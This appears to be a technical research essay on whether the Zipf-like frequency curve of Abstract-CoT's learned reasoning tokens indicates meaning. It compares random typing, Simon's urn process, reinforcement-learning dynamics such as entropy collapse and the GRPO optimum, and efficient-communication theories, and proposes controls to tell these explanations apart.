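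A test of the power law should report the size of any misfit as well as whether it rejects the law. *Statistical laws in linguistics* points out that with enough data, even a trivial departure from the law becomes statistically significant. Piantadosi goes further and doubts that comparing simple formulas is worth much for language, since none of them is exactly right. In a large collection of American English, he found systematic departures from the fitted curve even among the 25 most common words. This is a fair objection to demanding a perfect fit from 64 tokens, but Ramji and colleagues draw a conclusion about what produced the frequencies. Clauset and colleagues argue that the exact form of a distribution can matter a great deal for such conclusions, even though "heavy-tailed" is often description enough.

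The same analysis would quantify two comparisons that have so far been made only by eye. One is between the model with the warm-up and the cold-start model, whose frequencies Ramji and colleagues judged less like a power law. The other is between codebook sizes. The 512-token version would be better for detecting a power law than the 64-token version, because it covers 2.7 powers of ten in rank and supplies eight times as many data points. Ramji and colleagues also trained Abstract-CoT on four different models, and the fitted exponents would give a first idea of how much the curve varies between training runs.

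## Does random typing explain the pattern?

Random typing is the best-known argument that a text can follow Zipf's law without meaning anything. A typist hits keys at random, including the space bar, and the strings between spaces count as words. The frequencies of these words roughly follow Zipf's law. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot worked out the idea in the early 1950s, and the psychologist George Miller simplified it in 1957. Zanette quotes a later passage in which Miller argued that a dozen monkeys chained to typewriters would produce the same frequency curves as human authors, and concluded that "Zipf was wrong".

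Random typing doesn't explain the Abstract-CoT curve that Ramji and colleagues plotted, because the argument depends on words being made of several keystrokes, and an abstract token is a single keystroke. Random typing does, however, make predictions about strings of tokens.

### How random keystrokes produce a power law

Suppose a keyboard has K equally likely letters and a space bar with probability p. Each letter then has probability (1 − p)/K, and the probability of a particular word of L letters is proportional to

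((1 − p)/K)^L

Longer words are individually rarer, but there are more of them, because K letters can form K^L different words of length L. Sorting by frequency puts all the one-letter words first, then all the two-letter words, and so on. The rank r of a word of L letters is therefore roughly proportional to K^L, which makes L roughly ln r / ln K. Putting this into the first expression gives

f(r) ∝ r^(−s), with s = 1 − ln(1 − p) / ln K

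Since ln(1 − p) is negative, s is always a little above 1. Miller used K = 26 and p = 0.18, about the share of spaces in English text, and got s = 1.06.

With these values, and no empty words, each one-letter word makes up 0.69% of all words typed, and the 26 of them take ranks 1 to 26. Each two-letter word makes up 0.022%, and they take ranks 27 to 702. Adding a letter makes a word about 32 times rarer and the number of possible words 26 times larger. The exponent is close to 1 because those two factors are close.

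The curve in this simple version is a staircase, since all words of the same length are equally likely. Unequal letters smooth the steps but complicate the mathematics. Perline and Perline (2015), in *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law*, credit the first fully rigorous analysis to Conrad and Mitzenmacher, who published it only in 2004. On logarithmic axes, the curve eventually stays between two parallel straight lines. If the letters have probabilities q₁ to q_K, the exponent is the value of s that solves

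q₁^(1/s) + q₂^(1/s) + … + q_K^(1/s) = 1

For a keyboard with two letters, hit 50% and 25% of the time, and a space bar hit the other 25%, s is 1.44. Larger alphabets usually bring it closer to 1. Perline (2015), in *The Random Division of the Unit Interval and the Approximate -1 Exponent*, proved this for letter probabilities that come from breaking a stick at random points. The same process produces one of the rival curves for a codebook of 64. When he simulated 26 such letters, the words gave a nearly straight line with a slope of about −1, even though the letters didn't follow Zipf's law.

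*Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (Berman, 2025) applies the random-typing model to language models. Their ordinary tokens are strings of characters, cut from text by a fixed procedure, so Berman expects somewhat Zipf-like token frequencies even from random text. He warns that a language model trained on real text will reproduce such frequencies, but "this does not by itself indicate deep understanding or linguistic competence". The warning applies equally well to abstract tokens, but his explanation of the frequencies doesn't, because abstract tokens aren't made of characters.

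### Single tokens are letters, not words

Random typing produces a Zipf-like pattern because longer words are individually rarer but more numerous. Neither condition holds for these tokens, whose names are only labels. The model chooses TOKEN_AE in one step, just as it chooses TOKEN_A, and neither is built from the other. A longer name therefore doesn't make a token rarer, and there is no growing supply of longer tokens to fill the higher ranks.

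Zanette describes a version of random typing in which the letters are still random but the spaces are placed so that every word has the same length. All possible words are then equally likely, so their counts differ only by chance and Zipf's law disappears. A codebook is the simplest case, with every word one letter long.

The first warm-up round of the Abstract-CoT experiment was close to random typing. Its traces were drawn uniformly, so every token had the same expected frequency. The skewed curve appeared only after the model began generating its own traces.

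Random typing can turn an alphabet that doesn't follow Zipf's law into words that do, but it has no mechanism for making the alphabet itself follow the law. Making the keys unequal can match any curve, but only if the key frequencies are set to follow that curve from the start. For example, if the typist hits TOKEN_F a fifth of the time, TOKEN_F will make up a fifth of the output.

### Counting strings of tokens as words

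The random-typing model is relevant if an analyst counts whole traces as words, because the marker that ends a trace then works like the space bar. If the 64 tokens are equally likely and each has a 1 in 60 chance of being the last, traces average 60 tokens and the formula gives an exponent of 1.004. That is closer to Zipf's ideal value of 1 than the exponent for Miller's English keyboard.

But most traces would occur only once, so little of this power law would be visible. The table shows what to expect from a million traces.

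| Tokens in trace | Possible traces | Ranks | Expected occurrences of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 to 64 | 260 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 65 to 4,160 | 4 |
| 3 | 262,144 | 4,161 to 266,304 | 0.06 |

Berman defines a critical length at which a given word is expected to occur once, which here is about 2.3 tokens. Under random typing, about 97% of the traces would have three or more tokens, and almost none of those would repeat. The rank-frequency curve would have two steps, followed by a long flat tail of traces that each occur once.

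The small codebooks that Ramji and colleagues trained would therefore test random typing better at this level, even though they are nearly useless for fitting a power law to single tokens. With two tokens instead of 64, the critical length rises to about 14, so many more traces should recur. A one-token codebook is an exception. *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin, 2020) shows that random typing with a one-letter alphabet gives a geometric curve instead of a power law, so each rank's frequency is a fixed fraction of the previous rank's.

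Trace lengths provide another test that doesn't require any repeats. If the model stopped at random, one-token traces would be the most common, two-token traces slightly less common, and so on. About 12% of traces would reach the 128-token limit. A clear peak at, say, 40 tokens would rule out this kind of stopping, although it wouldn't show why the model stopped there.

An analyst could also cut the traces into pairs or triples. If the tokens are equally likely, so are the pairs, and the curve is flat again. If the tokens are unequally likely but independent, the probability of a pair is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In that case, even a set of tokens that follows Zipf's law exactly doesn't automatically produce pairs that do. The most common pair makes up about 4.4% of all pairs and the pair at rank 8 about 1.1%, which is a fourfold drop where Zipf's law requires an eightfold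 one.

As strings of a fixed length get longer, the curve approaches a lognormal. This is because the logarithm of a string's probability is a sum of independent terms, one for each letter, and sums of many such terms tend towards a bell curve. Perline and Perline found that when words can have any length up to a limit, the most common words still follow a power law, but the middle of the distribution is close to lognormal.

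Perhaps one token has become a separator. TOKEN_F is an obvious candidate, since the space is the most common character in written English. Ramji and colleagues describe the traces as having no internal delimiters, but the model could have developed one without anyone noticing. The strings between TOKEN_Fs would then be the words, and they might follow Zipf's law.

Random typing produces a power law among the strings whether or not TOKEN_F separates anything. If TOKEN_F makes up 21% of the tokens, as the top token would under an exact Zipf curve, and the other 63 are equally likely, the exponent for the strings is 1.06. If the analyst instead picks a token with a 5% share as the separator, the exponent is 1.01. Splitting on almost any token would give a power law, so finding one is no reason to think that the chosen token is a space.

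### Does random typing fit real language?

Random typing produces a curve that resembles the one for real words, but closer comparisons show differences. *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg, 2010) compared ten English texts, including *Hamlet* and *Moby-Dick*, with random texts of the same length in words. It tested three versions of random typing. In the first, all characters including the space were equally likely. In the second, the space had its own probability, and in the third every character did. Some of these probabilities came from earlier papers and others from the English texts.

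For each text, they measured the highest rank (the number of different words), the average rank and the standard deviation of the ranks. They then compared each value with its average in simulated random texts. The closest match, for the average rank in *A Christmas Carol*, was 36.8 standard deviations from the random-text average. Real texts mostly had smaller vocabularies than random ones. The plots also differed, with the random texts showing humps among the common words and long plateaus among the rare ones.

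Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg admit that untested settings of the random-typing model might fit better. They doubt it, though, because writers take words nearly ready-made from a mental stock rather than assembling them letter by letter. A model choosing from a fixed codebook also selects ready-made units, so in that respect it is more like a writer than a random typist.

The first of their three measures is of little use for a codebook, because there can never be more than 64 different tokens. The average rank works well. In a sample of 60,000 tokens, it would be about 32 if all tokens were equally likely and 13.5 under an exact Zipf curve. That difference is easy to detect, and TOKEN_F's large lead in frequency already rules out equally likely keys.

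In *Zipf's Law and Avoidance of Excessive Synonymy*, Manin (2008) disputes the random-typing derivation's assumption that the number of different words grows exponentially with their length. In a Russian frequency dictionary and in *War and Peace*, the number rises and then falls. Manin concludes that random typing can't prove that Zipf's law is uninteresting for language, even if it is. Zanette adds that, under random typing, the exponent should depend on the size of the alphabet. Comparisons between languages don't show this, and the differences in exponent seem to be more related to how much a language inflects its words.

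These are strong objections to random typing as an account of how people produce words. They are less useful for defending the inference that tokens are meaningful because their frequency plot looks like Zipf's law. If a rough resemblance counts as evidence of meaning, a meaningless process that produces an equally rough resemblance undermines that evidence. Using finer tests to rule out random typing requires applying the same tests to the learned tokens, and Ramji and colleagues haven't reported doing so.

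### Is random typing an efficient code?

Miller presented his derivation as an alternative to theories of efficiency, writing that the law follows "without appeal to least effort, least cost, maximal information". Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues reply that random typing is itself an optimal code.

To give every item on a list its own string of letters and keep the average length as short as possible, someone should give the shortest strings to the most common items. With the letters a and b, the two most common items get "a" and "b", and the next four get "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb". Random typing with equally likely letters produces this arrangement because every shorter word is more probable than every longer one and every possible string is used.

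The proof requires all letters to be equally likely. If a typist hits "a" 60% of the time and "b" 20%, "aa" is more common than "b", and swapping their frequencies would save keystrokes. Perline and Perline note that such reversals always occur when letter probabilities are unequal. Random typing with unequal probabilities, the more realistic version, is therefore not exactly optimal by this measure.

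Several related papers use the result to argue against random typing as a baseline. *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law for word frequencies* (2016) says the result challenges the view that random typing is unrelated to optimisation. *The optimality of word lengths* (2022) rejects the baseline partly because random typing is already optimal and partly because it is psychologically implausible. *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law of abbreviation* (2015) notes that randomly typed words don't come from a vocabulary with agreed meanings. *On the class of coding optimality of human languages* (2025) says it is a mistake to treat random typing as proof that the law can arise without optimisation, but concedes that a simple random process can easily produce the law.

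That concession is enough for the present question, because an arrangement can be optimal without anything having optimised it. The physicist Wentian Li wrote in 1998 that random typing can mimic an effort-saving process, "but not purposely". The monkeys' strings are as short as possible for their frequencies, but they don't stand for anything. Whether efficiency shapes real codes is a separate dispute, and it hardly arises for single abstract tokens, which all have the same length.

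### What rejecting random typing would show

Rejecting random typing with equal keys shows that the tokens are not equally likely, not independent of one another, or both, but it doesn't show that they mean anything. LauraGG's small-scale attempt at Abstract-CoT produced nearly identical nine-token traces. If a typist chose from 64 equally likely tokens, two nine-token traces would match about once in 18 quadrillion tries. LauraGG's traces therefore depart further from random typing than *Moby-Dick* does, yet replacing them with random tokens did not make the model's answers worse.

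A match with random typing would not show that a code is meaningless, either. Manin mentions the well-known result that a random sequence of letters carries the most information per letter. A code with no redundancy would therefore look like random typing to anyone who only counted its tokens.

The mathematics also works when the keys have meanings. Manin describes a version by the linguist Pierre Guiraud, who built the meanings of words from elementary contrasts such as animate or inanimate. A word can take either side of a contrast or leave it open. Words that specify more contrasts are more numerous, but each one is rarer, so they produce a power law in the same way as longer strings of letters. Manin finds the scheme too rigid because many contrasts can't be combined. For example, no verb differs from "laugh" only in being inanimate. The scheme would also quickly outgrow a small codebook.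 Six contrasts give 12 meanings that specify one contrast and 60 that specify two, which together are already more than 64 tokens can cover.

A useful null model for the curve that Ramji and colleagues plotted has to explain why some tokens became more likely than others. Random typing takes the probability of each key as given, but in Abstract-CoT the token probabilities changed during training.

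## Could training alone make some tokens common?

When a model trains on its own output, the tokens it already uses often are also common in its training data. This could create a feedback loop that makes some tokens common even if none of them stands for anything. In 1955 Herbert Simon showed that feedback of this kind can produce Zipf's law. Abstract-CoT has several stages where such feedback could occur, though none of them automatically produces a power law. Token use was already uneven at the end of the warm-up, before the model had received any reward.

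### Simon's process and a fixed codebook

Zanette describes Simon's process as two rules for adding the next word to a text. With probability α, the word is new. Otherwise it repeats an earlier word, chosen in proportion to how often each has appeared so far, so a word with 20 uses is ten times as likely to come next as a word with two. In a long text this gives

f(r) ∝ r^−(1 − α)

If one word in twenty is new, the exponent is 0.95. The exponent approaches 1 as the rate of new words falls, but that rate can't be zero. New words keep filling the rare end of the curve and reduce the older words' share.

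A codebook of 64 tokens soon runs out of new words. If the tokens are equally likely, all of them appear after about 300 draws on average, which is only a few traces. After that, α is zero and only the repetition rule applies.

That rule on its own is equivalent to repeatedly drawing a ball from an urn with a fixed set of colours and putting it back with another ball of the same colour. The urn figures here are worked examples, not published measurements. If the urn starts with one ball in each of 64 colours, the long-run shares behave like the pieces of a stick broken at 63 random points. The most common colour gets about 7% of the draws, whereas Zipf's law requires 21%.

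Stronger feedback makes the shares more unequal. If each draw adds four balls instead of one, the chance that two random draws match is about 7%, the same as under an exact Zipf distribution. But the rarest colour typically gets less than one draw in a billion, compared with 0.3% of draws under Zipf's law.

The urn's starting contents matter too. With 100,000 balls of each colour at the start and one added per draw, the shares typically move by about 0.3% of their initial values. Abstract-CoT's first training phase probably supplied millions of evenly spread tokens, so one-for-one feedback would have had little effect. But if a colour's chance of being drawn rises more than proportionally with its count, a single colour is eventually drawn almost every time.

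Even a good fit to Simon's process would not prove that a code is meaningless. Zanette interprets the repetition rule as a simple picture of context, in which the words for a subject become more likely to recur once a text has that subject. Abstract tokens could recur within a trace for a similar reason. Repetition across rounds of training, however, requires only that the model learn from its earlier output.

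### How the warm-up could skew token use

Fairly small differences between the tokens' scores are enough to produce a Zipf-like curve. With 64 tokens and an exponent of 1, the scores of the most and least common tokens differ by ln 64, or about 4.2. By comparison, if a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 0.001%, their scores differ by 11.4.

New tokens could get unequal scores by accident. Hidden states for different prompts often have something in common, and a token whose random vector happens to match that common part would score well on every prompt. But in the cold-start experiment, the model initially used all the tokens about equally, so the random vectors can't have made much difference at first. The first phase of the warm-up should also have kept the scores even, because it trained the model to predict tokens drawn uniformly at random.

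The model then trained on its own traces. Ramji and colleagues did not filter these traces for correct answers, which would have favoured useful tokens. Usefulness could still have had an indirect effect, because training on the answers changes the same network that chooses the tokens. Even so, a token could become common during the warm-up without helping the model answer questions.

One possible cause is chance. Each time a model learns from a finite sample of its own tokens, some are slightly over-represented, and the next model inherits the error. Let D be the probability that two randomly chosen tokens differ. If the next model reproduces the frequencies in a sample of N tokens exactly, then on average

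D′ = D × (1 − 1/N)

This is because two tokens from the new model have a 1/N chance of being copies of the same sampled token. Otherwise, they differ with probability D.

A rough calculation shows that this drift is far too slow. The warm-up had three rounds of two phases each. If Ramji and colleagues divided their 600,000 warm-up examples evenly among these phases, each phase had 100,000 traces. With 60 tokens per trace, N is six million. Drift would then need about 360,000 rounds to lower D from 0.984, its value for equally common tokens, to 0.928, its value under exact Zipf. Even if tokens within a trace were so closely related that each trace counted as one draw, it would take about 6,000 rounds.

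Something in the learning process must therefore have amplified small differences. Sampling temperature could do this. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so values below 1 favour tokens that are already likely. The model generated new training traces five times during the warm-up. If it did so at a temperature of 0.5 and learned each set of frequencies exactly, a token that began 10% more common than another would end up about 21 times as common. At 0.9 its lead would grow only to about 18%, and at 1 it would not grow at all. Ramji and colleagues don't report the temperature they used. A low temperature would make an existing power law steeper, but it would not turn a differently shaped curve into a power law.

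Ordinary supervised training can also concentrate probability on fewer tokens. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes how training a model to convergence usually lowers its entropy, because the model makes likely tokens in its training data more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Ramji and colleagues made three passes through the data in each warm-up phase. If the model exaggerated these differences in its own traces each time, the effect would have built up from round to round.

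The length of the training traces could also make one token common. The initial random traces had, on average, about a quarter as many abstract tokens as there were tokens in the written reasoning. At that ratio, a written chain of 1,500 tokens would get about 375 abstract tokens, almost three times the later limit of 128. Training on traces this long could teach the model to keep generating until the software stops it, and to fill the leftover positions with a default token.

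Filling of this kind could explain why TOKEN_F is so common, but not the Zipf-like decline among the other tokens. Suppose a trace has 50 tokens spread evenly over the codebook, followed by 13 copies of TOKEN_F. TOKEN_F then makes up about 22% of the trace, close to what Zipf's law predicts for the top rank, while the other 63 tokens make up about 1.2% each. Ramji and colleagues don't report how often traces reached the limit. Comparing how often TOKEN_F appears early and late in each trace would show whether it is mostly filler.

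### Entropy collapse and codebook collapse

Reinforcement learning can act only on tokens that the model samples. Because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, it makes a useless token more likely when the token appears in a good attempt and less likely when it appears in a bad one. If the token's use is unrelated to the score, these effects cancel out on average. But it can still become more common if, for example, it appears mostly in longer traces and longer traces lead to better answers.

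The same training often makes a model's choices less varied, a problem known as entropy collapse. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive an approximate formula for the change in entropy after an update:

ΔH ∝ −E[A(a) × L(a) × π(a)]

Here π(a) is the probability of token a, A(a) is its advantage, and L(a) is how far its log probability is above the average. Rewarding a token lowers the entropy if the token is already likely and raises it if the token is unlikely. A model's most likely choices tend to be among its better ones, so entropy usually falls.

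Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and app-use tasks, and found that GRPO reduced entropy by nearly 90%. A related method that used each batch of attempts for only one update reduced it considerably less. The number format also contributed, because rounding to 16 bits made it harder for unlikely tokens to gain probability. In one experiment, correcting the rounding and switching to a more precise 16-bit format made entropy rise instead of collapse. How concentrated the probabilities become can therefore depend on software details unrelated to what the tokens mean.

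Other recent work describes similar declines. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that entropy fell 63%, from 0.188 to 0.070, over 250 steps of a search agent's training run. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that models trade entropy for accuracy early in training and stop improving once entropy has collapsed. But lower entropy can also mean that a model has learned something. *Long-MDR* (2026) therefore calls a collapse premature only when entropy drops sharply while the reward is still below the level the model could eventually reach.

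These studies measure how unpredictable the next token is in a particular context, whereas a rank-frequency curve combines all contexts. Entropy collapse therefore skews the curve only if the same tokens become likely in many contexts.

LauraGG's small-scale attempt, which produced nearly the same nine tokens for every prompt, is an extreme case of this. The original Abstract-CoT curve is much less concentrated. A 90% fall in the entropy of the combined counts would leave only 0.6 bits, whereas an exact Zipf distribution would have about 4.9. Reinforcement learning also made some rare tokens more common, which simple collapse would not do.

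Codebook collapse is a related problem, in which a model stops using much of its codebook. When training updates only the codes that the model selects, a rarely selected code has little chance to become useful. To guard against this, *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* sets the initial codes by grouping similar examples, and adds random noise when assigning examples to codes so that more of the codebook gets used.

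Accuracy rose as the codebook grew from 2,500 to 10,000 codes, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly between 10,000 and 40,000. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* suggests that the larger codebooks contained under-used codes, though it gives no usage figures. Abstract-CoT's performance also stopped improving beyond 64 tokens, so its rarely used tokens could be surplus too.

### When does reinforcement learning give a power law?

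Because GRPO penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, we can work out where training would end if it ran long enough. Ramji and colleagues do not report this result. The derivation here simplifies their experiment by treating each token as a separate choice with a fixed value, although a judge scored whole outputs in the experiment.

Let q(i) be the probability of token i in the reference model, p(i) its probability after training, and v(i) its value. Training maximises

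Σ p(i) v(i) − β Σ p(i) ln[p(i)/q(i)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one token to another can't improve the total. This means that v(i) − β ln[p(i)/q(i)] must be the same for every token, which gives

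p(i) ∝ q(i) × exp(v(i)/β)

If the reference model uses all tokens equally, q(i) drops out. The result is then a power law with exponent s only if the value of the token at rank r is

v(r) = v(1) − βs ln r

To produce a Zipf-like pattern, value has to fall with the logarithm of rank, so the drop in value from rank 1 to rank 2 must equal the drop from rank 32 to rank 64. Nothing in GRPO makes this happen. If value falls by the same amount from each rank to the next, the frequencies fall exponentially. If all tokens have the same value, all tokens are equally common.

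An approximate power law is easier to get. If the tokens' values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5β, their frequencies follow a lognormal curve, which is hard to tell from Zipf's law with 64 tokens. When β is small, the differences in value can be tiny. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* used a β of 0.001 for its own GRPO training, so a standard deviation of 0.0015 would be enough. Small accidental differences between tokens could therefore produce a Zipf-like curve if training reached the optimum. Ramji and colleagues don't report their β, and one million episodes may not have been enough to reach the optimum.

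In the main experiment, the reference model already used the tokens unevenly. If every token had the same value, the optimum would simply be the warm-up frequencies. Some of the final curve could therefore be inherited from a stage that never selected tokens for their usefulness. An analyst could separate the two contributions by computing

ln[p(i)/q(i)]

for each token, from its frequencies before and after reinforcement learning. Under the simplified model, this equals v(i)/β plus a constant. It would show which tokens reinforcement learning favoured and whether those gains alone follow anything like a power law.

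### What the cold-start run rules out

The cold-start run comes closest to testing reinforcement learning from a flat reference. Its result was less Zipf-like, which is good evidence that GRPO does not always turn a flat codebook into a Zipf-like one.

The cold-start result doesn't rule out an explanation based on the warm-up, because that run also skipped the stage in which the model repeatedly learned from its own traces. It also isn't a clean test of how reinforcement learning changes the use of working symbols, because the cold-start model did no better on MATH-500 than the original model and may never have learned to use its tokens. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* reports an even larger failure without supervised training on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems was 21.4%, compared with 63.3% for the full method.

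### Controls that would separate training from meaning

Ramji and colleagues could start from the same warm-up model and replace the judge's scores with random numbers. If TOKEN_F still became more common than the other tokens and the curve took the same shape, better answers could not be the reason. But random rewards might still change the model. Petrenko and colleagues cite work by Shao and others that improved accuracy with random rewards, and suggest that the training strengthened preferences the model already had. Ramji and colleagues would therefore need to measure how much the curve changed under each kind of reward.

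Repeating the whole procedure with several random seeds would show how stable the curve is. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* reports averages over five seeds for its own models. In an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, the top share would usually fall between 5% and 11%. A much narrower spread across seeds would count against urn-like feedback, but it would not prove that the tokens are meaningful, since the temperature or the penalty could also produce similar curves each time.

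Shuffling the prompts against the traces would test the warm-up more directly. Each time the model generated a set of traces, the experimenters would pair every trace with a different prompt before training on it. The training data would contain the same number of each token, but the traces would no longer carry information about the prompts they were paired with. If token use became just as uneven, the skew at the end of the warm-up would not depend on a link between tokens and problems. If token use stayed nearly even, such a link would probably be part of the cause.

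## Do theories of efficient communication predict it?

Zipf explained his law by arguing that speakers and listeners each try to save effort, and that word frequencies settle into a compromise between them. The mathematical versions of this idea derive an uneven curve from symbols that take unequal effort to use, from a conflict between speaker and listener, or from a vocabulary that keeps growing. Abstract-CoT has none of these in any obvious form, and when all symbols take the same effort, using them equally often conveys the most information. If Zipf's explanation did carry over to Abstract-CoT, a Zipf-like curve would be some evidence that the model uses its tokens to pass information to itself.

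### The most information for a given cost

Mandelbrot, who also analyzed random typing, asked which word frequencies would give the highest entropy for a given average effort if some words take more effort than others. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues justify maximizing entropy by pointing out that words can't carry more information about meanings than their own entropy, so raising the entropy raises the limit on how much information they can carry.

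Let c(r) be the cost of the word at rank r, and let λ set how heavily cost counts against entropy. The quantity to maximise is

−Σ p(r) ln p(r) − λ Σ p(r) c(r)

The same reasoning as for the KL-penalised reward in GRPO gives

p(r) ∝ exp(−λ c(r))

The shape of the curve therefore depends on how cost changes with rank. Suppose that a word's cost is its number of letters and that the most common words get the shortest strings. With an alphabet of N letters, length grows roughly as ln r / ln N, as it does in random typing. The formula then becomes a power law:

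p(r) ∝ r^(−λ/ln N)

If cost instead rises by the same amount from each rank to the next, the frequencies fall exponentially. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues mention several parts of human language that follow an exponential curve, including part-of-speech tags, colour words and kinship terms. These are small sets, more like a codebook than a language's whole vocabulary.

The derivation doesn't explain why the exponent should be near 1. The exponent is near 1 only if λ is close to ln N. With 26 letters, for example, each added letter would have to make a word about 26 times rarer.

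For single abstract tokens, c(r) is the same at every rank, so the formula gives each of the 64 tokens a share of 1/64. To produce an exact Zipf curve, c(r) would have to rise with the logarithm of rank, just as value would have to fall with it in the GRPO optimum.

Mandelbrot's formula gives a power law for whole traces if their cost is their length, because traces are made of tokens as words are made of letters. This power law would be hard to observe because few traces would occur more than once. The formula also makes all traces of the same length equally likely, so every token is equally common within them. The theory therefore predicts a flat frequency curve for Abstract-CoT's tokens, although it produces Zipf's law for words.

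### What does an abstract token cost?

Every abstract token takes one step to generate. At each step the network computes a score for every permitted token, so a rare token takes no more computation than a common one. People may find common words easier to recall, but the network has no obvious equivalent.

The reward doesn't penalize the number or choice of abstract tokens either. Ramji and colleagues publish the judge's full instructions, which concern the quality of the response and never mention these tokens' number or choice. The only other term in the reinforcement-learning objective is the KL penalty, which can preserve an uneven frequency curve from the warm-up but doesn't penalize any token in itself. Ramji and colleagues discuss other methods that reward short reasoning directly, but they control trace length with a fixed limit.

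During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's average output became shorter on the three main tests but grew from 2,195 to 3,438 tokens on AIME'25. These totals include the answer, so they don't show whether the traces themselves became shorter.

If every token takes the same compute to generate, Zipf-like frequencies reduce how much information a trace can carry. When the 64 tokens are equally common and independent, a 60-token trace can carry up to 360 bits, or 6 bits per token. Under an exact Zipf distribution, each token carries at most 4.86 bits on average, so the trace can carry at most 292 bits. The model would need about 23% more tokens to carry 360 bits.

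An efficient model still wouldn't necessarily use its tokens evenly. Four tokens can form almost 17 million different sequences, or about 28 for each of the 600,000 warm-up examples. With a trace of 60 tokens, the model could leave most of the capacity unused without confusing two problems. The hidden states can carry information as well. Efficiency is therefore only a weak reason to expect a flat curve, and no reason to expect a Zipfian one.

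### A conflict between speaker and listener

In Zipf's own account, the speaker would prefer to use a single word for everything, since that leaves nothing to choose or remember. The listener would prefer a different word for each meaning, since that leaves nothing to guess. In 2003 Ramon Ferrer-i-Cancho and Ricard Solé turned this conflict into an optimisation problem, in which a computer adjusts a table of links between words and meanings to reduce a weighted total of the two efforts:

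Ω = g × H(meaning | word) + (1 − g) × H(word)

The first entropy is the listener's remaining uncertainty after hearing the word, and the second is the speaker's effort. The weight g runs from 0, where only the speaker matters, to 1, where only the listener does. According to the summary in *A decentralized route to the origins of scaling in human language* (Urbina and Vera, 2019), the simulations pointed to an abrupt transition at a critical weight, where Zipf's law appeared.

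A short calculation shows why the transition matters so much. If each meaning has exactly one word, the listener's remaining uncertainty is H(meaning) − H(word), and the total becomes

Ω = g × H(meaning) + (1 − 2g) × H(word)

The meanings have fixed probabilities, so only the last term can change. The total is lowest with one word for everything when g is below ½, and with a separate word for each meaning when g is above ½. At exactly ½, every code that gives each meaning only one word has the same total, whether its word frequencies are Zipf-like or flat. The objective alone doesn't select Zipf's law at any weighting, so if a simulation finds it, the result must depend partly on how the search proceeds or where it stops.

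Urbina and Vera replaced the single table with a population of 128 simulated agents, each with its own table of 64 words and 64 meanings. In each round, a speaker chose a meaning at random. With probability ℘ it used its most ambiguous word for that meaning, and otherwise its least ambiguous. If the listener already linked the word to the meaning, both agents dropped their other words for that meaning. If not, the listener added the link.

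When ℘ was below 0.3, the agents kept almost all the words in use, and above 0.6 they kept almost none. At ℘ = 0.52, the number of meanings per word followed a power law with an exponent of 1.08. Urbina and Vera picked this setting because its exponent was closest to 1, and they fitted the line by least squares on a log-log plot, the method that Clauset and colleagues warn against. The simulation shows that 64 words can develop a rough power law without central control. But it needs a moderate preference for ambiguous words, and nothing in Abstract-CoT's training supplies one.

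The roles are also different in Abstract-CoT, where one network both produces and uses the trace, and the same reward trains it to do both. A single network could in principle face competing pressures to make tokens easy to produce and easy to interpret, but Ramji and colleagues don't describe any such pressures. The later positions can also read the whole prompt directly, whereas a human listener depends on words to find out what the speaker means. The trace may help the network work out the answer, but it doesn't have to convey the question.

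### Codes that keep growing

Solé later took part in an attempt to remove the dependence on a tipping point. Corominas-Murtra, Fortuny Andreu and Solé (2010), in *Emergence of Zipf's Law in the Evolution of Communication*, assume that the two efforts are equal:

H(word) = H(meaning | word)

The speaker supplies as many bits as the listener still lacks. The paper acknowledges that this condition alone doesn't produce Zipf's law, since an exponential distribution could be adjusted to have the required entropy. It therefore also assumes that the code starts with one signal and gains another at each step, with the frequencies changing as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. Each old signal then loses the same proportion of its use to the new one, so the ratios between the old signals' frequencies never change.

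As the number of signals n grows, the ratio of the code's entropy to its maximum, ln n, must also settle at a constant strictly between 0 and 1. The ratio would approach 1 if the frequencies fell more slowly than a power law with an exponent of 1, and it would shrink to zero if they fell faster, because the entropy would stop growing. The exponent must therefore be 1. In simulations with 10,000 signals, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues got fitted exponents between 1.01 and 1.06.

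The argument depends on n growing without limit, but the codebook is fixed at 64 tokens. At that size, power laws with exponents of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 have entropies of about 5.8, 4.9 and 3.4 bits, or 96%, 81% and 57% of the maximum. All three therefore satisfy the requirement that the fraction lie between 0 and 1. The experiments with codebooks of up to 512 tokens don't test a growing codebook either, because Ramji and colleagues trained a separate model for each size. A closer test would add tokens to one model in stages and check whether the ratios between the old tokens' frequencies stayed the same.

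*Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics* (Bellina and Servedio, 2025) treats an exponent of 1 as the best trade-off between the speaker's interest in a compact code and the listener's interest in an informative one. In several European languages, frequencies follow this exponent for roughly the 8,000 most common words and then fall more steeply, mostly with an exponent near 2. Bellina and Servedio attribute the steeper fall to the limits of human memory. People can't keep learning new words for every concept, so they combine old ones, as in "water bottle". German joins such combinations into single words, and its exponent for rarer words is only about 1.5. When Bellina and Servedio counted strings of one to five words together, the exponent stayed near 1 throughout.

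Their measure of the listener's interest, which they call relevance, is the entropy of the frequencies, with words that occur equally often counted as one. In a long text, thousands of words occur only once or twice, so relevance is well below the ordinary entropy of the words. With 64 tokens and tens of thousands of uses, most tokens would have a unique count. The two entropies would then be nearly equal for almost any frequency curve, which removes the trade-off that is supposed to favour Zipf's law.

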